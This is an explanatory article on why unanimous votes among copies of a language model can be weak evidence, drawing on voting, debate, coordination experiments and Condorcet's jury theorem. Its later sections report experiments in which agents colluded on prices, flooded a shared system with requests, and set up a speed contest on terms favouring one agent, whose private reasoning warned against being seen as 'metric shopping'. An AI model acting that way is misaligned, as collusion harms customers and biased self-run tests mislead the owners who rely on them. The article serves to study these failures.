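# Unanimity as a warning sign in groups of AI agents

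## What it means for AI agents to agree

Developers who want a reliable answer from a language model often put the same question to several copies of it and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Suppose a hospital's system asks eight copies which of four drugs to give a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. The question is hard, but all eight copies choose option B. A doctor who sees "8 out of 8" on the screen has to decide how much more to trust the answer than if a single copy had given it.

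In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) study a medical system much like this one. In each round it draws eight answers from one model, each with written reasons. If the answers differ, the system searches a medical library for documents relevant to the disagreement, adds them to the prompt and asks again. It stops when all eight answers match, or after eight rounds.

People trust such a vote because, in ordinary life, they count agreement between independent reviewers as evidence. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, gives the examples of three engineers who check a bridge and two pilots in a cockpit. The engineers have studied under different teachers and worked on different bridges, so one may notice a crack that the others miss, but eight copies of a model have no such separate histories.

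### What copies of a model have in common

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Instances of one model share its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to text, so they also share whatever it learned from the training data, including errors and gaps. They often have identical prompts too. An agent is a model together with software that lets it use tools, store notes or exchange messages. A homogeneous panel is a group of agents that are all instances of one model.

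Two instances with the same prompt can still give different answers, because a model's text is partly random. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects the probabilities for later tokens, so one different word early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Eight instances with the same prompt then produce the same text, apart from small numerical differences between computers, so they agree whatever the question is.

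The other source of difference is context, meaning all the text that an instance has in front of it: the prompt, documents, tool output and earlier messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by the company that develops the Claude models, lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another: its context, its scaffolding (the software around the model) and the model itself. In a homogeneous panel, every instance runs the same model. A developer can give one instance a search engine and another a calculator, or tell one to act as a cardiologist and another as a pharmacist. These measures work through the context, because a search result is more text to read and a role is a sentence in the prompt that leaves the instance's training unchanged.

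Even instances with different contexts may depend on a single source. If eight instances search separately and all find the same faulty article, or summaries of it, their reports look like independent confirmations. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how the problem grows when agents summarise and pass on reports, because the agreement between the reports can become easier to see than their shared source.

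Panels of different models vary more than panels of copies of one model, but less than the brand names suggest. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that separately developed models often have similar designs, overlapping training text and similar training methods.

### Where agreement serves as a signal

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, calls running the same task several times "voting" and recommends it when a developer needs more confidence in the result. A later guide, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), advises developers to decide before building anything how they will combine the answers, for instance by majority vote or by averaging confidence scores. Much of this practice follows one of three procedures.

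The simplest is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced for problems that take several steps of reasoning. The developer prompts a model to write out its reasoning, samples many solutions (40 in their main experiments), sets the reasoning aside and keeps the most common final answer. If the final answers are $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

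$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. Developers can then use the winning answer's share of the samples as a measure of confidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues give a reason for expecting this to work. A hard problem usually allows several correct lines of reasoning, and these all end at the same answer, while mistaken lines go wrong in different places and are less likely to meet.

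*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the sampled chains of reasoning as independent, and they are in the sense that no chain influences another. But they can all share the same bias, as tosses of a loaded coin do.

In multi-agent debate, the instances influence one another. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the procedure with copies of one model. Each instance first answers alone. The software then copies the other instances' answers and reasons into each instance's context and asks for an updated answer, repeating this step for several rounds. The procedure is meant to spread good arguments through the group and eliminate bad ones through criticism.

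A panel of AI judges rates someone else's work, often another model's. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had each judge score an answer separately, then combined the scores by vote or average. They chose three judges from different model families so that no single model's preferences would decide the result. Other panels lack that variety. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines panels in which one model casts all 16 votes on which of two versions of a product will do better with real users in an A/B test.

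Agreement among AI judges can determine what a system accepts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, describe developers who keep an example for training a new model only if enough judges agree on it, so a mistake the judges share can pass into the new model. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, study the strictest rule, under which a system accepts an AI-written database query only if every judge calls it correct. They chose unanimity because accepting a wrong query can silently corrupt later work, whereas rejecting a correct one only leads to a human review. The rule is cautious, but people never review the queries that every judge calls correct.

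### Four explanations of one tally

The eight votes for option B could have come about in at least four ways.

The question may have been easy for this model, even if most doctors find it hard. If the training data covered the combination of illnesses well, almost any instance would have answered correctly, so eight correct answers would not be surprising.

Or the instances may share a bias that pushes them towards the same wrong answer. For example, B may have been the standard treatment for decades until the guidelines changed recently, and most of the training text may be older than the change. Taking more samples doesn't help. As *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out, a model that is confidently wrong repeats its error on most samples, which gives the error a majority.

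If the instances read one another's answers, some may have changed theirs to agree. Suppose five chose B at first, three chose C, and then the three switched. They may have switched because one of the five cited a fact they had missed, or merely because they were outnumbered. The second case is conformity, which means adopting an answer because others hold it rather than because of their reasons. If C was the right drug, the discussion has led a correct minority to give the wrong answer.

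Any shared answer might also have been good enough. Perhaps B and C work equally well, and the hospital only needs every ward to stock the same one. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on an experiment with a simpler version of this situation. Agents chose between two meaningless options, with no reward for agreeing and no right answer, so the group could not be wrong whichever option it settled on.

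The table gives an invented vote for each case.

| Explanation | First vote | Final vote | Is B the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question was easy | 8 for B | 8 for B | Yes |
| The instances share a bias | 8 for B | 8 for B | No |
| Some instances yielded | 5 for B, 3 for C | 8 for B | Possibly |
| Any common answer would do | 4 for B, 4 for C | 8 for B | No better or worse than C |

The doctor sees only the final vote, which doesn't show why the panel agreed. Wang, Wang and Yang make the same point about a panel of physicians. The physicians may all have known the answer, they may all share a misconception, someone may have forced a vote, or one of them may have found the evidence that settled the matter. Only the record of the discussion would show which. If a system stops as soon as all answers match, every question that reaches agreement ends with 100 per cent of the votes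 on one option, so the final percentage cannot separate the good cases from the bad. An easy question and a shared bias are even harder to tell apart, because even their complete voting records are identical. Distinguishing them requires something other than votes, such as the reasons behind the answers or a fact from outside the panel.

Agreement in a real vote can have mixed causes. For example, six instances may share a bias and two others may yield to them. The fact that the instances are copies doesn't by itself count against their answer, because shared training makes them agree on what the model learned correctly as well as on what it learned wrongly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) starts from the working rule that "more samples and more agreement mean a more reliable answer" and separates the sources of agreement on wrong answers. Some of this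 agreement arises mechanically, because a vote always selects the most popular answer, and some may come from errors that a particular model tends to repeat.

### Facts and conventions, first votes and later ones

Agreement can be evidence about a fact, or it can be a goal in itself. If a drug is wrong for a patient, eight agents voting for it do not make it right. Conventions, however, are correct because people follow them, as with driving on the left in Britain. Similarly, agents that write software together need a common date format, and any format will do if they all use it. Many practical choices involve both a fact and a need to agree. Some databases suit a project better than others, but it also matters that the whole team uses the same one.

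Confusing the two can cause problems in both directions. When a developer tells a panel to reach a consensus on a medical question, agreement becomes a goal, which makes the resulting consensus weaker evidence. Reid and colleagues note that prompts of this kind can induce conformity. Agents can also agree on an arbitrary matter without having coordinated. Anthropic describes a joint game project in which the agents were all built on one model and started at the same moment, and many of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) exactly the same name. That name was no more correct than any other, and separate branches need different names.

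The possible causes of unanimity also depend on when the agents agree. Conformity cannot explain a unanimous first vote, in which agents answer before seeing one another's answers. The remaining explanations are an easy question, a shared bias or a common habit in arbitrary choices. After discussion, conformity is also possible. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction between blind spots common to all agents, which come from how someone specified the system, and conformity, which arises as the agents interact. Self-consistency and judges who score separately produce only first votes. If each judge can see the earlier verdicts, only the first judge casts a first vote. Debate produces answers from both before and after discussion, and a developer can compare them if the software has kept the early ones. Agreement after discussion is not necessarily worse, because discussion can correct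 a wrong majority, though it can also overturn a correct one.

### How much a unanimous vote should count

Let $p_1$ be the probability that an answer is right given that one instance gave it, and $p_8$ the probability that it is right given that all eight instances gave it, for questions of the same kind and difficulty. The other seven votes add $p_8 - p_1$. This difference is practically zero for identical prompts at temperature zero, and could be large for eight reviewers with independent errors. For a homogeneous panel with ordinary sampling, it falls somewhere in between, depending on how likely all eight instances would have been to give the same answer if that answer were wrong. If a shared bias makes unanimity about as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, then unanimity is little evidence that the answer is right. Near-unanimity, a vote in which all agents or all but one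 give the same answer, raises the same problem.

Whether to check the answer also depends on the stakes. A unanimous panel still has a probability $1 - p_8$ of being wrong. If a wrong answer causes a loss $L$, a check has cost $C$, and the check reliably catches the error in time, then checking is worthwhile whenever $(1 - p_8)L > C$. The same 8–0 vote may therefore justify skipping the check for sorting email but not for a prescription.

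Unanimity is sometimes itself a reason to check an answer. Competent reviewers working separately should occasionally disagree when a question is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. If a panel never disagrees on such questions, its answers probably have a common cause. Gradient Institute therefore advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a potential red flag.

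## Agreement as coordination

Unanimity is the goal rather than a warning sign when agents need a convention, such as one file format for all the parts of a program. If seven of eight agents choose one format and the eighth chooses another, the program breaks. AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* gives the everyday example of friends who want to eat out together. They need to agree on one place and one time, but many combinations would work.

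*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple formal version of these coordination problems. Two players each choose one of $n$ options without communicating. Both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Each option is as good as any other so long as both players choose it, so studying the options more closely doesn't help. A player who picks at random matches the other with probability $1/n$, and no strategy guarantees a higher probability.

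People usually beat those odds because some options stand out. If two players win a prize for calling the same side of a coin, they do well to call heads. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such an option a focal point, a term from the game theorist Thomas Schelling.

Copies of one model have an advantage here, because they tend to favour the same options. If two copies choose independently, and each picks option $i$ with probability $q_i$, they match with probability

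$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2,$$

which reaches 1 when the model always gives the same answer. Ballestero and colleagues put open questions to 16 models and to human volunteers, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, and rewarded them for matching a partner of the same type. Copies of one model matched 72 per cent of the time on average, and people 31 per cent. The shared training that weakens eight votes as evidence about a drug is an asset when the task is to turn up at the same place.

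### How a group settles on an arbitrary choice

Two players who cannot see each other need a focal point, but the members of a larger group can watch one another and follow the majority. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested whether copies of a model do this without being rewarded for it. This is the experiment with two meaningless options that Öz reported. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

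In each simulation, all the agents ran on one model, and half started with each option. The software picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices under random names, and asked which option it wanted to support. Then it picked another agent. The agents had no memory, and nobody asked them to agree. A run ended when all the agents agreed or when each had chosen ten times on average. The researchers named the options "k" and "z" because most models are biased toward one of two meaningful words. The bias toward "yes" over "no" was too strong to correct. They also swapped the letters at random to cancel out weaker biases.

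In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. If $N_+$ of the $N$ agents support the first option and $N_-$ support the second, the average opinion is

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}.$$

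It equals 0 for an even split, and $+1$ or $-1$ for a unanimous group. The probability $P(m)$ that an agent chooses the first option followed one rule in every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it fitted poorly:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

Here $\tanh$, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to $+1$. The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, sets how steeply it rises. At $\beta = 0$, an agent is equally likely to choose either option, whatever the others have chosen. At a very large $\beta$, it always joins the majority. Physicists use the same rule for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

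A group moves towards consensus only if $\beta$ is above 1. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, a share of 60 per cent, so $m = 0.2$. If $\beta = 0.5$, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of only 55 per cent, so the lead tends to shrink. If $\beta = 2$, the probability is 69 per cent and the lead tends to grow. In general, the expected opinion of the next agent is $2P(m) - 1 = \tanh(\beta m)$, which is close to $\beta m$ when $m$ is small, so a small lead grows only if $\beta > 1$.

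The lead stops growing where $m = \tanh(\beta m)$, and this can happen before the group is unanimous. At $\beta = 1.5$ it happens at $m \approx 0.86$, or 46 to 47 agents out of 50. A few agents keep straying because, even when all the others agree, an agent picks the unpopular option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A nearly unanimous group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any moment. That number falls below one when

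$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N,$$

which is also the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive for full agreement. It is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. Below the threshold, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows exponentially with its size.

In most models $\beta$ falls as the group grows, while the threshold rises. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that the two cross at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The first version of the study, *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies* (2024), gave about 50 for Llama 3 70B because it used the weaker condition $\beta > 1$.

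### Why large groups fail to agree

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, traces the falling $\beta$ to the way models read the list rather than to social behaviour. When Itkin ran the original prompt with six models, agents followed a 75–25 majority at every group size, but some models became worse at detecting slight majorities as the list grew. When Itkin added the count for each option to the prompt, GPT-4o's $\beta$ stopped falling. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed slight majorities at every size without the counts.

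However, when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which option was more common, its accuracy did not fall with the length of the list. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found little difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks. The most likely interpretation is that the model counts well when asked to, but less well when asked which option it wants to support.

| Model | Largest group that agrees, De Marzo and colleagues | Largest group that agrees, Itkin |
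|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | about 1,600 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | no limit |

The two columns differ partly because Itkin uses the condition $\beta > 1$, and Itkin does not claim that the absolute sizes are comparable. "No limit" applies only to sustaining a majority. DeepSeek-chat's $\beta$ stays near 1.9 at every size, which by the formula above would sustain a majority of about 97 per cent in a group of any size, but only groups of up to about 45 agents would reach full unanimity in a reasonable time.

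De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". The agents had no task that required a common choice, so their agreement is a success only for someone who needs them to choose the same thing. When a question has a right answer, the same tendency to follow the majority can bias a debate's consensus.

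### Agreement when something is at stake

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, gave agents a reason to agree and a reason to hold out. Each of 36 agents had to choose red or blue. If all 36 chose the same colour within 50 rounds, each agent earned £0.20 if it was the colour the researchers had assigned to that agent as its favourite, and £0.15 if it was the other. Without unanimity, no agent earned anything. In all but one set of games, half the agents favoured each colour. Each agent could see only the choices of its neighbours in a network.

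Six open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 per cent. In comparable experiments with people, the rate ranged from 18 to 95 per cent across conditions. ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games, or 71.7 per cent. Its agents rarely held out against a majority of their neighbours, and they sent messages describing parts of the network that the recipients could not see.

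The shape of the network mattered even for this model. In a network of nine tight clusters of four agents, it never reached consensus without messages, but did in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange them. An agent that follows its neighbours has no reason to switch once its own cluster agrees, so the network can get stuck with some clusters red and others blue. Letting agents message everyone helped some open models a great deal and others not at all. Qwen 2.5 3B succeeded in all 30 such games when the other agents were labelled as language models. Unanimity is hard to reach in a group of this sort, and every member gains from it.

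Even so, a group may settle on an option that its agents would not have chosen alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which copies of one model met in pairs, remembered their last five meetings, and earned points for saying the same word. A single Llama 3.1 agent tended to choose "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, which varied with the model and the words, every group that reached consensus settled on the same word. A developer who ran such a group ten times and got the same word each time might take this as evidence that the word was right, but the repetition only reflects how the group reaches agreement.

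### When agents should act differently

In an anti-coordination problem, agents do best by making different choices. Two delivery robots should not enter the same narrow corridor from opposite ends, and two researchers with a limited budget should not run the same experiment by accident. Ballestero and colleagues model this by reversing the payoffs of the coordination game, so that both players receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Players who choose at random from $n$ options succeed with probability $(n-1)/n$, which is 96 per cent for the 26 letters of the alphabet. For these players, anti-coordination is easier than coordination whenever there are more than two options.

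Copies of a model did worse than people when the goal was to give different answers. They matched 27 per cent of the time, against 3.5 per cent for human pairs. In their written reasoning, the models often had the right plan, to choose something obscure, but two copies with the same plan can choose the same obscure answer. Raising the temperature reduced these matches. It also reduced matches in the game that rewarded them, as expected, since $\sum q_i^2$, the probability that two copies match, is the success rate in that game and the failure rate in the other.

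*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when it told each model that its partner was a copy of itself. Several small open models did well in games that rewarded matching but came close to the worst possible result in games where the players needed to differ. Two larger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark for uncoordinated play in nearly every kind of game, so copies do not always make the same choice when they need to differ.

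Anthropic's August 2026 experiments include anti-coordination failures in more realistic work. In the game project, 18 out of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number of requests. With no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Repeating a request is sensible for a single agent with a job to run, but it blocks the system when every agent does it.

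The company also reports two other results as conformity, but they have a different structure. One comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The agents could talk to one another, yet they settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. The loss came from the strategy they settled on rather than from acting alike, since they would have been just as unanimous and much better off if they had all cooperated.

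The other result comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because competition can also drive identical sellers to one price, close to their cost. Collusion means holding the common price above that level, which is successful coordination for the sellers but makes customers pay more.

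Agents that need to act differently can use something that distinguishes them, such as a number or a place on a rota. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested random numbers on groups of nine agents that shared two resources, A and B. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. When each agent in a group saw a different number, 9 of 24 groups completed all eight, although the total number of requests to A across all groups barely changed. A number that all nine agents share cannot help them act differently, because it does not distinguish them. Similarly, agents using a rota all agree on one rule that gives each of them a different slot.

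### A search that the agents divided

Copies can also divide work by talking. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Over time the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

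With the model Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws, while agents of the same model that worked separately, each on an assigned section of code, found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens, against 6.5 million for the separate agents, and about half the flaws it found were outside the core parts of the code, where Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Within those core parts, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The experiment therefore shows that copies given the same prompt can spread out over a large search, but not that talking made them more efficient at searching the same code.

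Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. Low overlap is useful in a search like this because each method added flaws that the other missed.

Giving agents a forum does not guarantee that they will divide up the work. When Anthropic asked another group of agents each to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have told one another their plans. The company's test with facts divided among agents showed that a group can also talk without using what its members know.

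### Would a different common answer have been equally good?

Cases are hard when agreement and quality both matter. Suppose five copies of a model are planning an online shop, and all five recommend building it as many small services instead of one large program. The team needs a single design, because half of each would not work. But the choice of design also matters, because one may fail under heavy traffic that the other could handle.

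Let $v(a)$ be the value of design $a$ if the whole team uses it, and let $c$ be the loss if the team splits between two designs. If the agents all agree on a design, they avoid $c$ entirely, whichever design it is. Whether they picked well depends on $v(a) - v(b)$, where $b$ is the best alternative. Their unanimity is only evidence that they picked well, and it has all the weaknesses of eight votes for a drug.

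A developer can separate the two by asking whether a different common answer would have been equally good. A different file format usually would have been, so the team can get on with its work, but a different drug would not, so the panel's agreement needs outside support. The shop's design involves both kinds of choice. Another naming scheme for the services would have worked as well, but another architecture might not have, so the developer should spend the money on a traffic test rather than on reviewing the names.

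Anthropic's cases also differ on this question. In the prisoner's dilemma, a different shared answer, cooperation, would have been better. Among the 18 branches, a different shared name would have been just as bad, because the problem was sharing a name at all. With the prices, the answer differs for the sellers and their customers, so the developer first has to decide whose interests count.

It is risky to let the panel judge whether one large program would have done as well, because copies that share a bias towards small services will probably share it again when they answer. A test that the agents design themselves can have the same defect. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents ended their conflict by holding a speed contest. The agent assigned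 to Rust had proposed a contest that it expected Rust to win, and its private reasoning included a warning not to be seen as "metric shopping". The others conceded, and all three agents then backed Rust. The agreement was useful because the program needed a single language, but a contest on terms that favoured Rust could not establish that Rust was the best choice for the program's owner.

The best choice can change with time. Before anyone has written code, two file formats may be equally good. After a year, when thousands of files use one of them, switching would take a lot of work. Avoiding that work is a reason to keep the format, but it does not mean the agents were right to prefer it at the start.

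## What independent voters would do

When a question has a right answer, such as which drug suits a patient, how much a unanimous vote should count depends on how independent voters would have behaved. A developer who knows how often independent voters agree, and how often they are right when they do, can use those rates as a baseline for a real panel. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the first part of this baseline in 1785.

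### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Every voter picks the right answer with the same probability $p$, which is greater than 1/2. The voters are also independent: for someone who already knows the right answer, one voter's choice gives no clue to another's. If there are $n$ voters and $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

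$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ large enough for a majority. According to the theorem, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as $n$ grows. At $p = 0.7$, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three voters, 90 per cent with nine and about 97 per cent with 21.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Suppose two voters join a panel of $n = 2m+1$. They can change the result only if the two sides were one vote apart. If the wrong side was ahead, the newcomers rescue the panel when both are right. If the right side was ahead, they spoil the result when both are wrong. The net gain is

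$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}(2p-1),$$

which is positive whenever $p > 1/2$. The rest of the theorem follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large panel the share of right votes settles close to $p$, and $p$ is more than half.

If $p$ is below 1/2, the gain is negative, so every extra pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time have a correct majority only 27 per cent of the time. The comparison with 1/2 applies to each question separately. A model that gets 90 per cent of a test right may still have a $p$ far below 1/2 on a question where its copies share a bias.

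### How far to trust nine votes out of nine

$P_n$ is the reliability of a majority before anyone has seen the votes. The votes themselves add information. Suppose the two answers were equally likely at the start, and all $K$ voters choose B. If B is right, this happens with probability $p^K$. If B is wrong, it happens with probability $q^K$, where $q = 1-p$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is right, given the unanimous vote, is

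$$\frac{p^K}{p^K + q^K} = \frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^K}.$$

For nine voters at $p = 0.7$, $(q/p)^K$ is $(3/7)^9$, or about 0.0005, so the unanimous answer has about a 99.95 per cent chance of being right.

That is far above the 90 per cent for majorities among nine voters in general, which include many narrow votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that the same formula covers split votes if the majority's lead replaces $K$. In a 5–4 vote the lead is one, so the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter. In a 7–2 vote the lead is five, so the majority is right 98.6 per cent of the time.

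Each vote for B multiplies the odds that B is right by $p/q$, here 7/3, and each vote against B divides them by the same number. Nine votes for B therefore multiply the odds by about 2,050. If B started with a 1 per cent chance of being right, a unanimous vote would raise that to about 95 per cent, compared with 99.95 per cent if B started at even odds. With four drugs to choose from instead of two, unanimity would usually be even stronger evidence, because independent mistakes would be spread across three wrong drugs.

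### Independent voters often disagree

The figure of 99.95 per cent seldom applies, because independent voters are rarely unanimous. Nine independent voters at $p = 0.7$ all agree with probability $p^9 + q^9$, where $q = 1 - p$, which is about 4 per cent. If nine copies of a model with that accuracy agree on half of all questions, they don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the 99.95 per cent figure doesn't apply to them.

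Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often a panel visibly splits, with at least two votes on each side. They leave out lone dissenters partly because a single voter's slip is enough to produce one. The formula follows from counting the votes that are not splits. All $K$ voters are right with probability $p^K$, and all but one are right with probability $Kqp^{K-1}$. Together these make $p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$. The same sum with $p$ and $q$ exchanged covers the votes in which all, or all but one, are wrong. For four or more voters, the probability of a split is therefore

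$$P_{\text{split}} = 1 - p^{K-1}(Kq+p) - q^{K-1}(Kp+q).$$

With 20 voters at $p = 0.9$, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet the panel splits about 61 per cent of the time. The table applies the formula to a few other panels.

| Accuracy of each voter | 8 voters: unanimous | 8 voters: split | 20 voters: unanimous | 20 voters: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 74% | 0.1% | 99% |
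| 90% | 43% | 19% | 12% | 61% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.3% | 82% | 2% |

Unless voters are perfectly accurate, a split vote becomes nearly certain as the panel grows. Sasahara and colleagues found that at accuracies below 80 per cent, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. This first happens with 14 voters at 70 per cent accuracy and with six at 60 per cent. A divided panel often still has a correct majority, so a user who stops trusting a panel at the first sign of disagreement may be rejecting good answers.

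### The dissent deficit

When a panel disagrees less than the formula predicts, Sasahara and colleagues call the gap a dissent deficit. To measure it, a developer estimates $p$ from questions with known answers, calculates the expected rate of splits, and compares it with how often the real panel splits. If eight voters with 90 per cent accuracy split on 5 per cent of questions instead of the expected 19 per cent, the deficit is 14 percentage points.

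Dependence between the voters can cause a deficit, but so can easy questions. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions for 14 independent voters whose average accuracy is 70 per cent. In one set, every question has $p = 0.7$, and the panel splits on 95 per cent of them. In the other, half the questions have $p = 0.51$ and half have $p = 0.89$, and the panel splits on only 73 per cent. A developer who knew only the average would find a deficit of 22 points, although the voters are independent on every question. Sorting the questions by difficulty before making the comparison would fix this, but that usually requires knowing the answers.

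Unequal accuracy has a similar effect. If four of five voters are always right and one is always wrong, their average accuracy is 80 per cent, and the formula predicts 3–2 splits on 26 per cent of questions, but every vote is actually 4–1. If three are always right and two always wrong, every vote is 3–2, though the formula predicts such splits only 58 per cent of the time. A developer who knows each voter's accuracy can replace the formula with an exact calculation. Copies with the same prompt don't have this problem, but copies with different tools or roles can, and so can panels of different models.

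Having as many even splits as independent voters would, or more, does not prove that voters are independent. Sasahara and colleagues describe four voters who are all right on 50 per cent of questions, all wrong on 10 per cent and split 2–2 on the other 40 per cent. Their errors tend to coincide, yet independent voters of the same accuracy would split 2–2 on only 26 per cent of questions.

On any single question, copies of one model can be exactly the voters that the formula describes. If the prompt and settings stay the same, each sample is a separate draw from the same probabilities, and $p$ is the model's chance of getting that question right. But $p$ can be high or low, and the formula gives the same result when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. Copies that are right 90 per cent of the time on one question and 10 per cent of the time on another therefore split equally often on both. Across a whole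 test, a panel of copies will show a deficit if $p$ is close to 1 on many questions (because they are easy) or close to 0 on many (because the copies share biases), and the size of the deficit doesn't show which.

### When more agreement means less confidence

Under Condorcet's assumptions, each additional matching vote makes an answer more credible. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed that if there is a small chance that the whole process has gone wrong, each further matching vote past a certain point can lower the probability that the answer is right. This result is known as the paradox of unanimity.

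Take witnesses who must say which of two people committed a crime. Each is normally right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. But there is a 1 per cent chance of a common fault, such as a misleading photograph that they all saw beforehand. If the fault is present, all of them name the same person, and that person is the culprit half the time. Let $c$ be the chance of a fault and $r$ the chance that the shared verdict is right when there is one. If the two people were equally likely culprits at the start, a unanimous verdict from $K$ witnesses is right with probability

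$$\frac{(1-c)\,p^K + c\,r}{(1-c)(p^K+q^K) + c}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, $c = 0.01$ and $r = 0.5$, this gives the following figures.

| Witnesses, all agreeing | Chance of agreement without a fault | Chance of a fault, given agreement | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 1.5% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 7.7% | 96.2% |
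| 50 | 0.5% | 66.2% | 66.9% |

The first few witnesses raise confidence because they make an honest mistake unlikely. If there is no fault, four witnesses would all be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, so further witnesses have hardly any honest error left to rule out. But each new witness still makes unanimous agreement about 10 per cent less likely if there is no fault, while agreement remains certain if there is one. By the fiftieth witness, a fault is the more likely explanation.

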